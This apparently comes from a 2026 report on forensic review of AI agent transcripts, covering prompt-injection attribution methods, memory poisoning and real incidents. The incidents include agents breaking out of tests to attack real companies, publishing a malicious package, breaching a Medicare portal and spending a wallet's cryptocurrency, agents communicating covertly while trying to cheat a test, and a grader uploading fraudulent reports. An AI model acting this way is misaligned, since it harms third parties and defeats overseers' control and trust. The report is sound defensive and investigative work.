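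They also had Llama 3.3 check the finished transcripts for quality. It flagged 1,494 of the 1,500 harmless look-alikes, often citing suspicious content. A manual audit of 1,200 transcripts found 99.6% of them correctly labelled and confirmed that the model was wrong to flag the look-alikes. Operators should not expect this false-positive rate, because the model was checking labels rather than looking for attacks, and newer models are much stronger. But the result is a good reason to test an AI reviewer on harmless look-alikes before trusting its alerts.

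*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) advises anyone searching logs for a rare and serious event, such as a deleted database, to focus on missing as few cases as possible, because people can easily check the alerts by hand. That is reasonable for benchmark logs, but not for millions of ordinary runs, which would produce more false alerts than staff could check.

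### Tracing a known action to its source

An investigator has an easier job when someone has already noticed something wrong. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTracer*, start from a suspicious action and work backwards. If the furniture maker had noticed the message to the unknown address, the method would go roughly as follows:

1. Find the message in the logs, then go back to the user request that came before it, which is the employee's question about delivery dates.
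2. Use the agent's written reasoning to link each action to the information that prompted it. The result is a provenance graph, a map of what led to what.
3. List what the request authorised, using general rules about which supporting steps a task normally needs. Answering the supplier covers reading the email, looking up the schedule and sending a reply.
4. Mark the actions that go beyond this list, here the search for price agreements and the second message.
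5. Follow the marked actions back to where they began. If they lead to outside content such as the supplier's email, report an injection. If they don't, the agent may simply have made a mistake.

Yao and colleagues tested AgentTracer on 600 logs of successful attacks mixed with five months of ordinary logs from the coding agent Codex. It recognised 97% of the attacks, and in 94% it identified the exact log entry through which the injection had arrived. In a separate comparison on 100 attacks, they asked two general-purpose agents, Codex and OpenClaw, to investigate the same logs directly. Codex recognised 93% of the attacks and OpenClaw 89%, but they found the entry point in only about 70%.

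The researchers told the software which action had gone wrong, so the 97% doesn't measure how often it would find a hijacking in a search. They also don't report how often it would blame an injection for an innocent event. On 100 logs without attacks, they tested only the step that marks unauthorised actions, and it wrongly marked 3.5% of the legitimate links. In another 25 of the 394 links they examined, the agent had strayed from its task with no attacker involved, so an unauthorised action alone doesn't prove a hijacking.

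The method also depends on the agent's written reasoning. When the researchers linked actions by their order instead, detection fell from 98% to 78%, and accuracy in identifying the entry point from 91% to 74%. Anthropic's session transcripts omit the model's reasoning, so a customer who has only those would probably get results closer to the lower figures. Even when the reasoning is recorded, it may not show why the model acted.

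Without the agent's reasoning, an investigator can look for data that passed from one step to the next. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) describes a system that records where each value in a tool call came from and treats a value of unknown origin as hostile. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) points out that an ordinary tool-call log records the events and their times but not which output fed into which action. If the furniture maker has the text of the supplier's email, it can find the second address there. But some harmful actions, such as clearing the agent's memory, copy nothing from the injection, so there is no text to match.

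### Finding the words that caused an action

Attribution methods measure how much an output depended on each piece of the model's input. The simplest, leave-one-out, works like this:

1. Split the input into pieces, such as paragraphs.
2. Calculate the probability that the model would write the recorded action if it had the whole input.
3. Remove one piece and calculate the probability again.
4. Record the drop as that piece's score, then put the piece back and repeat for the next one.

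In symbols, the score of piece *i* is

*P*(action | whole input) − *P*(action | input without *i*)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model has a 40% probability of requesting the message to the second address. Removing the delivery schedule lowers the probability to 39%, so the schedule scores 0.01. Removing the hidden paragraph lowers it to 0.1%, so the paragraph scores 0.399 and is the likely cause. The investigator doesn't have to run the agent again, because the calculation uses an action already on record.

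An attacker can defeat leave-one-out by including the instruction twice. Removing one copy leaves the other, so both score close to zero. Investigators can instead test each piece alone, but this can fail when an attack needs two pieces together. Shapley values, which average a piece's effect over many combinations of pieces, handle both situations but require far more computation. *TracLLM* (2025) presents a faster way to search the combinations.

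*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model draws on each earlier word as it writes the next. The method averages the highest few weights in each piece of the text. It repeats this on 30 random selections of the pieces, so that copies of an instruction are less likely to appear together and share the model's attention. In one test, the researchers planted a malicious instruction five times in documents averaging about 11,000 words, then used each method to select five suspect pieces.

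| Method | Planted pieces found | Time per document |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 13% | 192 seconds |
| Shapley values | 55% | 456 seconds |
| Each piece alone | 77% | 4 seconds |
| TracLLM | 77% | 404 seconds |
| AttnTrace | 81% | 22 seconds |

Some instructions straddled two pieces, so even a perfect method with five guesses would have found only a little over 80%.

Providers of closed models don't reveal attention weights, so Wang and colleagues used a small open model as a stand-in. On text that had misled GPT-5, it found 92% of the planted pieces. But these were direct instructions to give a particular wrong answer, and a stand-in might respond differently to subtler ones. Most of the study concerns wrong answers to questions rather than harmful tool calls.

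*PromptLocate* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes software meant to mark the exact words of an injection. The software splits a text where its meaning shifts, uses a detector to find the segments that contain instructions, and then looks for attacker-supplied data after them. On four sets of simulated agent tasks, the words it marked overlapped closely with the real injections, scoring between 0.81 and 0.96 out of 1. It did badly on the long documents in Wang and colleagues' study, where it marked an average of 1,170 tokens (words or parts of words) per case, about 1,090 of them harmless.

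DataSentinel, the detector on which PromptLocate builds, also did badly on long inputs, flagging every clean document in Wang and colleagues' test. When they gave it only the three most influential pieces of text, as selected by AttnTrace, false positives fell to 6%, but it missed up to 21% of attacks, depending on the technique. An operator with long transcripts might therefore do better to check the text that most influenced each risky action than to run a detector over the whole record.

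An action can also have more than one source. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) gives the example of a travel booking in which one part of the record explains why the agent chose a tool and another explains where it got the reservation number. If the agent in the furniture maker's case had sent its reply to the wrong address, the employee's request would explain why it sent an email, and the hidden paragraph would explain why it used that address. An investigator who asked only why the agent sent an email could conclude that nothing was wrong.

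### Attackers who adapt, and attacks that researchers choose

Jia and colleagues designed eight attacks to evade their own method, for example by scattering full stops through the injection or putting the attacker's data before the instruction. Overlap scores stayed between 0.86 and 0.96. But these tests assume that someone has already flagged the text as contaminated. If an attack gets past the detector, the localisation step never runs.

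Wang and colleagues tried to write injections that would control the model while drawing little of its attention. AttnTrace still found the injection every time the attack worked. When they split each injection into four parts and scattered them through a document, AttnTrace found between 77% and 87% of the parts. The leading models they tried mostly resisted this attack, so the researchers had to remove the user's instruction to make it work. Yao and colleagues didn't test AgentTracer against injections written to fool it, for example by giving the agent a plausible justification to include in its reasoning.

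Researchers chose the attacks in all these studies. Yao and colleagues kept only injections that succeeded and led to a visible tool call. In *AgentDrift*, 29% of the injected texts name an address at the same invented domain, so a detector could score well by learning that domain and then fail on real attacks. Like tests with planted runs, these experiments probably overstate how well a review would do against an inventive attacker.

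Wang and colleagues did test one real-world instruction, which was hidden in an academic paper and called for a positive review. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to process the paper's 18,350 words and ranked the passage containing the instruction first. But the passage began with "IGNORE ALL PREVIOUS INSTRUCTIONS", so a simple word search would also have found it.

### What works on a saved record

Some ways of recognising an injection work only while the agent is running or if someone can run it again. *PIShield* (2025) presents a detector that reads the model's internal states as it processes a text. Pinjari and Saint-Germain describe MELON, a defence that runs the agent a second time with the user's task masked. If the agent still makes the same tool calls, something other than the user's task probably caused them.

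| Method | What it needs besides the transcript |
|---|---|
| Classifier in *AgentDrift* | Labelled examples to learn from |
| AgentTracer | A suspicious action to start from |
| AttnTrace | A known bad output, and a model with readable attention weights |
| PromptLocate | A text that someone or something has already flagged |
| PIShield | The internal states of the model that read the text |
| MELON | The ability to run the agent again |

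Replaying a run tests a suspected cause directly. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a method that replaces one step of a failed run, reruns everything after it, and counts that step as a cause of the failure if the outcome changes. In the furniture maker's case, an investigator could delete the hidden paragraph and see whether the agent still looked for the price agreements.

But even if nothing has been deleted, a replay may not repeat what happened, because model output varies between runs. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) therefore repeats a step many times and compares how often each outcome occurs. This can take many runs. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, the success rate of injections ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts, depending on the model. To have a 95% chance of seeing an injection succeed at least once, an investigator would need 34 replays at the highest rate and about 600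 at the lowest.

An attacker can also rewrite a web page after the attack, so the replayed agent reads something harmless. The investigator can supply a saved version of the page, but no saved version exists if the replayed agent opens a page that the original run did not. Providers retire models too, and a newer model may refuse an instruction that the old one followed.

Investigators may not be able to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw. Kirgis and colleagues note that this is hard because an agent's instructions can come from several places, including the software around the model and the model's provider.

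### Poisoned memory

All of this is harder if the harmful text arrives in one session and takes effect in another. *MemoryDojo* (2026) sets out the mechanism formally. Let *M*ₜ be the agent's memory after session *t*, τₜ the transcript of that session, and *x*ₜ the user's request. Then

*M*ₜ = *U*(*M*ₜ₋₁, τₜ)

*c*ₜ = ρ(*M*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

The process *U* updates the memory after each session, and the search ρ retrieves relevant entries, *c*ₜ, before the next one. An injection in one transcript can therefore enter the memory and be retrieved many sessions later.

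Suppose in March the furniture maker's agent reads an email claiming that the supplier now receives all price documents at a new address, which belongs to an attacker. The agent saves the address in its notes. In June the employee asks it to send the supplier the price agreements, and it uses the saved address. Neither transcript looks wrong alone, because the March one shows the agent noting a change of address and the June one shows it doing what the employee asked. If the operator keeps transcripts for only 30 days, the March one has been deleted by June.

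*Hidden in Memory* (2026) reports that planted text could make ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini store invented facts about a user, which could affect the assistant's later actions. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes research on memory entries that stay dormant until a sensitive topic comes up, and on sets of entries that are harmful only in combination. A reviewer reading such a set one entry at a time would have no reason to object to any of them. Removing the entries one at a time might expose the attack, but *DriftGuard* notes that this requires a full replay for every entry the agent retrieved.

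A simple rule such as flagging every run that reads from memory and then sends a message wouldn't help much, because harmless use of memory leaves the same pattern, according to *Retrieval Observability Bounds*. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that defences against ordinary injection only partly cover memory poisoning.

If the trail ends at a memory entry, Yao and colleagues suggest looking for the earlier session that created the entry and continuing from there. In a trial on 45 attacks that crossed sessions in this way, AgentTracer found the original entry point in more than 85%, though the researchers consider the trial too small to generalise from.

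### AI systems as investigators

An operator with millions of transcripts has to leave much of the reading to AI. A 2026 forum post, *How good are slop-vestigators?*, reports on how well AI models could repeat a human investigation of the German wiki that OpenAI agents had edited thousands of times. The researchers took 38 findings from a published report on the incident, gave twelve models the wiki's content and site records, and asked them to work out what had happened.

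Each model's score depended mainly on how many of the findings its report covered and partly on how well its summary described what had happened. Anthropic's Opus 5 did best, with an average of 51.5%, although in most of its longer runs an older model took over partway through. Models usually scored higher with more time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored 29% with ten minutes and 48.6% with two hours. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 refused every request to investigate.

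A low score doesn't always mean that a model missed the evidence, because the reports were limited to 3,000 words. When the researchers asked for 5,000 words, GPT-6 Astra's coverage rose by six percentage points. They also expect models to do well if asked whether a particular claim is true. An operator may therefore learn more from an AI reviewer by asking a specific question, such as whether the agent sent data to an address the user never mentioned, than by asking what happened.

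OpenAI's models were less likely than others to suggest that the agents came from an AI company's internal work. They still seldom suggested this when the researchers changed the records to make Anthropic's agents appear responsible. The researchers found no statistically significant bias in favour of a model's own maker, and in the comments they put the chance of a deliberate cover-up at about 5%. Whatever the reason, a company that reviews its agents with a single family of models may miss the same kind of evidence throughout its search.

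The models also had a fixed set of records. One commenter pointed out that in METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents, much of the difficulty seemed to be noticing that data were missing, asking for more and dealing with forged logs. Someone who replied guessed that models aren't very good at asking for more information. That would be a serious weakness when looking for a compromise, since products like Copilot have left entries out of their logs without warning.

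A hijacked run is also hard for an AI to review because the attacker may have written part of the record. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) warns that current defences look for instructions, so they can miss a false statement that the reviewer believes. Such statements don't always mislead reviewers. In one experiment the paper cites, comments claiming that code had already passed an audit did not significantly change the verdicts of eight AI code reviewers.

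*Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026) assumes that injected text may mislead the AI that maps a run. It compares that map with a second one, made without the attacker's influence. If the injected text has misled the AI, the two maps can differ, which is a sign of an injection.

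## Searches of old agent transcripts at Anthropic and OpenAI

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI searched old records of their own agents' runs for misconduct they had missed at the time. Unlike the experiments above, these searches looked for real incidents, and nobody knew beforehand how many there were. The agents had overstepped without any outside attacker, and both companies had kept unusually full records.

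### Anthropic's first search

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Two days later, Anthropic began checking its own security tests, in which a model has to break into a target machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Irregular, an outside partner, had supplied some of the tests, and neither it nor Anthropic knew that a configuration error had left those tests connected to the internet.

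Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have gone online. On the first day it saw signs that some had, and it stopped all its security tests. By the next day it had found three incidents, the earliest from April:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as its fictional target. In four separate runs it collected login credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of live data.
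- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and Claude used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it recognised that the company was real.

Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. One outsider did catch part of an attack, when PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package within an hour. But removing a package doesn't reveal who made it or what it has already done.

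The April incident went unnoticed in Anthropic's records for about three months, almost entirely because nobody had looked. Finding it took a day. Anthropic concedes that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that monitoring the logs in real time would have exposed the problem sooner.

### The January run that the search left out

In August, while gathering transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found a set of runs with internet access that its search had missed. It searched them and found a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times in all to abandon the task, but another configuration error prevented it. It then got into an outside party's machine, found a password in a file, gained administrator access and read one person's personal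 information.

The first search missed this incident because the run was not among the transcripts Anthropic searched, so a better detector would not have found it. Anthropic still had the record and recognised the incident once it searched the right transcripts. Anthropic says it had relied on an AI agent for the first search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

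The figure of 141,006 counts only the runs Anthropic searched, so it couldn't be used to detect the gap. To check for missing runs, a company needs a second list from a different source, such as the job scheduler's record of every run in the partner's tests. All four incidents happened in tests built by Irregular, so a complete list of the runs in those tests would have included the January one.

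The fourth incident also moved the known start of the problem back from April to January. An organisation that had used Anthropic's July statement to decide how far back to check its own logs would have missed about three months of them.

### What the scan of 481 million transcripts covered

Anthropic then cast a much wider net, over roughly 481 million transcripts. They included everything from its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, along with many tests unrelated to security, training runs and the logs of subagents. The scan had two stages:

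1. The first stage picked out transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses. It passed on 9.2 million, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million transcripts for incidents.

One person spending five minutes on each transcript would have needed more than 400 years of full-time work for the second stage alone. Anthropic says the scan found the four known incidents again and no others that were similarly severe or worse.

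The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes this as an exercise that almost no other developer could carry out. Anthropic had already found the January run before it started this scan, by compiling records for someone else to read, although the article remarks that it still took until August to find an incident from January.

The result has several limits. Anthropic doesn't give a number for milder cases. The scan covered many, but possibly not all, of the tests unrelated to security. Claude never reviewed the 98% of transcripts that the first stage set aside, so the search could have missed a run that went online without leaving a recognisable address in its transcript.

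Anthropic also doesn't list customers' sessions among the records it searched, so a customer can't learn from the scan whether someone hijacked its agent. The count of four doesn't include everything Claude did in other organisations' tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during the Institute's security testing.

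### Can two scans show how many incidents remain?

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting the marked fish in a second catch. The same method, called capture-recapture, can be applied to two searches for the same thing. If the first search finds *n*₁ incidents, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* incidents turn up in both, the estimated total is

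*n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and the large scan found four, including the same three. The estimated total is therefore 3 × 4 / 3, or four, which would mean that none remain to be found.

The method works only if the searches are independent, meaning that an incident found by the first is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. But Anthropic designed the large scan after studying the known incidents, and would presumably have changed it if it had failed to find them. Both searches also relied on AI to pick out cases, so both could miss an incident that is hard for an AI model to recognise.

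Suppose there were ten incidents, four obvious and six that no AI reviewer would recognise. If the first search finds three of the obvious ones and the second finds all four, the formula gives a total of four, although six more remain undetected.

Finding all four again is also weak evidence that the scan is sensitive. A scan that recognised only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty. The four were alike, since they all came from one partner's security tests, so finding them is little evidence of how well the scan would detect other kinds of incident.

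Anthropic checked whether its monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One type, which reviews transcripts after the event, would have missed one of the three. A search that used only that type could therefore have missed an incident even if it covered the January transcripts, the April transcripts and everything since.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI searched more records than Anthropic did. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament, describes a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The incidents it found included a breach of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

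OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics agency. It then broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, whose ordinary purpose is to give the public health statistics, and retrieved both public and non-public data. In Australian time, events went like this:

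- **19 June** (18 June in the US): The agent broke into the portal.
- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had documented the incident internally.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff noticed the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
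- **15 September:** The agency confirmed that the flaw was real.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese spoke publicly about what he called a "hack".

OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the breach and another four to report it. Better transcripts might have led to earlier detection but would not have sped up the reporting. In Information Age's timeline, Services Australia's investigation begins with OpenAI's email, so the agency apparently learned of the break-in by OpenAI's agent from OpenAI itself.

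OpenAI and the government seemed at first to disagree about what the agent had done. Albanese said the agent had written files to an internal server. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI's published account didn't corroborate this. OpenAI had mentioned only access to aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and a forensic investigation was still under way.

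Two weeks before Albanese spoke, OpenAI had told Services Australia by email that the model had been able to "create and read back a small test file", so the agent did write to the server. It is still disputed whether it wrote one small file or several, and the server's records would be the best evidence on that. The public account was less complete than the email, and anyone who read only that account would have had reason to doubt a government claim that was at least partly true.

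In the same email, OpenAI wrote that it had found "no evidence" of the model reading individual patients' records, other personal details or passwords. It said it had also found no signs that the model had deleted anything or left itself a way back in. This denial is more credible than Microsoft's denials about Copilot, because OpenAI had found the run, described what the agent did and offered the agency supporting evidence. The government could also compare OpenAI's account with its own records. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, Australian officials also knew of no access to personal Medicare information. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to members of parliament in October.

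### Nineteen published cases

On 16 September, OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or unauthorised behaviour during training or testing and promised to disclose cases more systematically, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. By 16 October the total had reached 19, according to Forlini's (2026) *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The earliest incident dated from January and the latest from 6 October. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

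The last four additions all dated from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In one of the four, a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it and used the money in it to complete a task. OpenAI discovered this in September.

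OpenAI had already used another AI model to grade the research task in the hospital case. That grader marked some responses correct and others incorrect, but didn't consistently flag how the agent had obtained the data. It was built to score answers, so an operator that counts this kind of grading as a search for misconduct will overestimate how much it has searched.

In the most recent case in the series, one of OpenAI's automated graders tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found in an evaluation. An AI reviewer that searches transcripts could also produce false reports. An operator can guard against this by having people or a separate system compare a sample of the reviewer's reports with the transcripts, including transcripts the reviewer marked as clean.

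OpenAI found and chose to report 19 cases out of billions of runs, so the number isn't a rate of misbehaviour. It also doesn't show how good the search was, because judging that would require knowing about incidents the search missed.

### What outside researchers found

Outsiders have found some agent activity from traces on public websites, without access to any company's transcripts. On 4 September, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a reconstruction of the German wiki episode based on the site's edit history, which still contained deleted pages. The next day, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). On 9 September, Fortune (2026) reported that the collective had identified 12 more sites where agents, seemingly OpenAI's, had taken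 unauthorised actions.

*Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) put the start date even earlier. The researchers, several of them from the non-profit lab Transluce, studied a security service that scans web addresses its users submit. They identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents trying to get around limits on their internet access. Agents were using the service this way by 6 March 2026, and there are weaker signs of it from November 2025.

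The records also showed three attempted hacks. Two were in late May, on the University of New Mexico and the data site Data USA. The third was on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 20 and 21 June. It came a day or two after the Medicare breach, so it was probably separate from the attempt in the parliamentary documents, which would mean that agents went back to the institute.

Cable and colleagues can connect only some of this activity to groups of agents that others had already attributed to OpenAI. Public traces show what reached a website, but rarely whose agent sent it or what that agent had been asked to do. OpenAI's transcripts could show both.

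A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* reported two more attempts, both crude and unsuccessful, on a US Department of Education database and on Library and Archives Canada. For this paper, the researchers also used records from a Portuguese web archive that agents had used to fetch pages. They wrote that they had "so far" found no instance in these datasets of agents reaching non-public information. They rightly limited this claim to the records they had examined, since other records could show something else.

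A few days before this second report came out, OpenAI said it had contacted dozens of affected organisations, including governments and universities, according to the Ukrainian news report *Протягом місяців агенти OpenAI атакували онлайн-бази даних, щоб знайти маловідомі факти* (Сизов, 2026). The report raises the question of when OpenAI should have known, since outsiders had needed only weeks to find evidence by looking through poorly secured web services.

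These outside searches come closer to the independent second sample that capture-recapture needs, because the researchers used different records and took no part in OpenAI's review. If OpenAI published the dates and targets of everything its review found, anyone could check what share of the outsiders' cases were on the list. That share would be a rough estimate of the review's sensitivity, because outsiders can find only agents that left public traces, and some of the activity may belong to another company.

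### How long discovery took

The table lists the cases whose dates are known well enough to calculate a delay. For the wiki and the web security service, the delay ends on the date of the outside researchers' report, though OpenAI may have known earlier. The starting dates for those two cases and the Hugging Face intrusion come from Cable and colleagues.

| Case | Start | Discovery or first report | Who found or reported it | Delay |
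|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Opus 4.6 enters outside systems | January | August | Anthropic, while gathering records for METR | 6 to 8 months |
| Agents use a web security service to get online | 6 March or earlier | 23 September | Outside researchers | At least 201 days |
| Earliest incident in Anthropic's first search | April | 24 July | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | 85 to 114 days |
| Agents write to the German wiki | 24 May | 4 September | Outside researchers | 103 days |
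| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | OpenAI, in its retrospective review | Up to 54 days |
| Cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI | 67 to 96 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 9 July | About a week after the event | OpenAI, whose monitoring had raised no alert | About a week |
| Grader's fraudulent reports | 6 October | By 16 October | OpenAI | At most 10 days |

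The week's delay for Hugging Face comes from Fortune (2026), in an article on OpenAI's technical report about the intrusion.

In six of the eight cases, an operator that deleted transcripts after 30 days would have lost the record of the first day before anyone reported the problem. Most of the delays are much longer than the 14-day median that Mandiant found for ordinary break-ins. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because these eight are just the cases that companies and researchers happened to publish, so they can't show how long a typical delay is.

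The two shortest delays are among the most recent, but recent delays would look short even if detection had not improved. A list published in mid-October could include an October incident only if someone had found it within days. As in the breach statistics, incidents that take longer to discover are still missing. Detection may well be improving, though. Forlini reports that after the incidents, OpenAI cut its models off from the live internet during training and testing and extended its monitoring for misbehaviour to all of that activity.

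The delays also depend heavily on what prompted each search. Anthropic looked in July because OpenAI had just disclosed its own incident, and OpenAI set up its page of published cases after the Hugging Face intrusion. If OpenAI had not disclosed its incident, the April incident and the configuration error that caused all four incidents might have gone unnoticed at Anthropic for much longer. Operators can avoid depending on other companies' disclosures by searching on a fixed schedule.

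### What would be different about a hijacking

These searches had advantages that an ordinary operator looking for a hijacked agent would lack. Anthropic's transcripts from January still existed in August. They came from the company's own tests, so it could read them without going through customers' private data. The incidents were also conspicuous. The runs in Anthropic's four cases lasted about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and one involved scanning thousands of machines. The furniture maker's hijacked run would contain nothing so conspicuous.

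Anthropic could also narrow its search with a simple question. In a test that is supposed to be sealed off, any response from a web address is suspicious, so the first stage could discard 98% of the transcripts. But the furniture maker's agent reads outside emails and writes to outside addresses all day, so the same filter would send nearly every run to the second stage.

In the hospital and cryptocurrency cases, the model's recorded reasoning included doubts about whether it was acting ethically, and in the cryptocurrency case also about whether it had permission. A reviewer can search for such passages, but a hijacked agent may not record any doubts, because it may treat the attacker's instruction as part of its job, and a careful attacker can include a reason for the instruction.

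Anthropic also misread some of what it found, even though it had full records. In July it wrote that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to a fault in the models, because Claude had repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation. In September, after rerunning parts of the transcripts with altered evidence and examining the models' internal states, it concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude said. Soon after publishing its September report, Anthropic corrected its account of how long the malicious package had stayed online and how many neighbouring systems the research model had entered. Both corrections concerned runs that it had identified seven weeks earlier and could reread at any time.

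## How the Hugging Face intrusion was reconstructed

In the searches described so far, each company looked through its own records. After the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, both Hugging Face and the company whose agents had attacked it held evidence, so investigators could check one side's records against the other's. No outsider was directing the agents, so this was not a hijacking, but the case gives a good idea of what a full reconstruction takes.

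OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when agents in the test escaped their isolated environment and reached the internet through a server that supplied them with software packages. While looking for a way to cheat on the test, the agents used leaked credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run code on its production servers. They took more credentials, four private code repositories and some private data.

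### Two investigations of one intrusion

At first, each company thought it was dealing with a separate incident. The table shows what happened at each company, based mainly on OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert reports scanning inside the research network. Responders trace it to a security test and let the test continue. | |
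| 5 July | After an outage, an alert leads responders to a break-in on the package server. They take the server offline. | |
| 7 July | Security tests resume. | |
| 8 to 10 July | Agents get back onto the internet. | Agents find 14 users' credentials in a public dataset. |
| 11 to 13 July | No alert about the intrusion. | Agents enter production systems. Staff detect them and cut off their access. |
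| 16 July | | The company discloses the intrusion and says it doesn't know which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. | |
| 19 July | An alert reports unusual activity on internal systems. Responders start stopping the tests. | |
| 20 July | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact the company. | Staff reply that they have already replaced two of them. |
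| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part. | |

None of OpenAI's three alerts was about Hugging Face. On 27 June, responders worked out that agents were using the package server as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. About a month earlier, another team had seen an agent use a message board and go online. Even so, OpenAI says that in early July the message board and its significance were not apparent to the leaders responsible for incident response. If asked whether agents were communicating without permission, those leaders could truthfully have said they weren't aware of it, although some of their colleagues were.

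On 5 July, responders preserved the package server's storage before rebuilding the server. This is presumably how OpenAI could later date the agents' first file there to 20 April and their first message to 12 May. Wiping the server without saving its storage might have erased much of that history.

Attacks on OpenAI's own systems triggered the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI says those attacks did not contribute to the Hugging Face intrusion. If the agents had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the intrusion. OpenAI says its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But it revised that monitoring after the incident, so this is weak evidence of how well the monitoring would work in a different incident.

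### How the companies found the connection

The agents had been storing data and tools in an account at a third company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. OpenAI's responders found the account on 20 July and discovered Hugging Face credentials among its files. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) recounts that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because of the intrusion. Hugging Face also told OpenAI that its own investigation had turned up the same Organization 1 account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's package server.

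Together, these clues left little doubt that the two companies were investigating the same events, though each would have been weaker alone. Hugging Face had begun replacing credentials as a precaution, so a replaced credential had not necessarily been stolen, although OpenAI reports that Hugging Face had detected the theft of these. The password for the Organization 1 account had leaked publicly, so an unrelated intruder could also have used it. The hostname was a direct link to OpenAI, but only someone who recognised it would have known that.

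The companies could make this match by comparing a few identifiers, without first exchanging all their logs. The same approach could help with a hijacking. If the furniture maker found the address its agent had sent the price agreements to, other companies could search their sent mail for it. They would need records of the agent's outgoing messages, but they wouldn't have to show anyone else what the messages said.

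### Logs from the agents' side

Hugging Face's own monitoring detected the intrusion, but the company relied heavily on logs from outside its network to reconstruct it. The agents had taken over a sandbox (an environment for running untrusted code) that a customer of the cloud service Modal had left open to the internet, and they used it as their base. Hugging Face retrieved some of the agents' logs from this sandbox while it was trying to stop the intrusion.

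From these logs, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes its description of the method. Investigators linked the logged actions to commands and to answers the agents had submitted in the test, then compared them with Hugging Face's own server records. The agents had encrypted much of their code and split it into pieces, and investigators could decipher most but not all of it.

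Hugging Face considered it impractical to reconstruct so many actions by hand, so it used AI. It first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because the filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model on its own machines also meant that it didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

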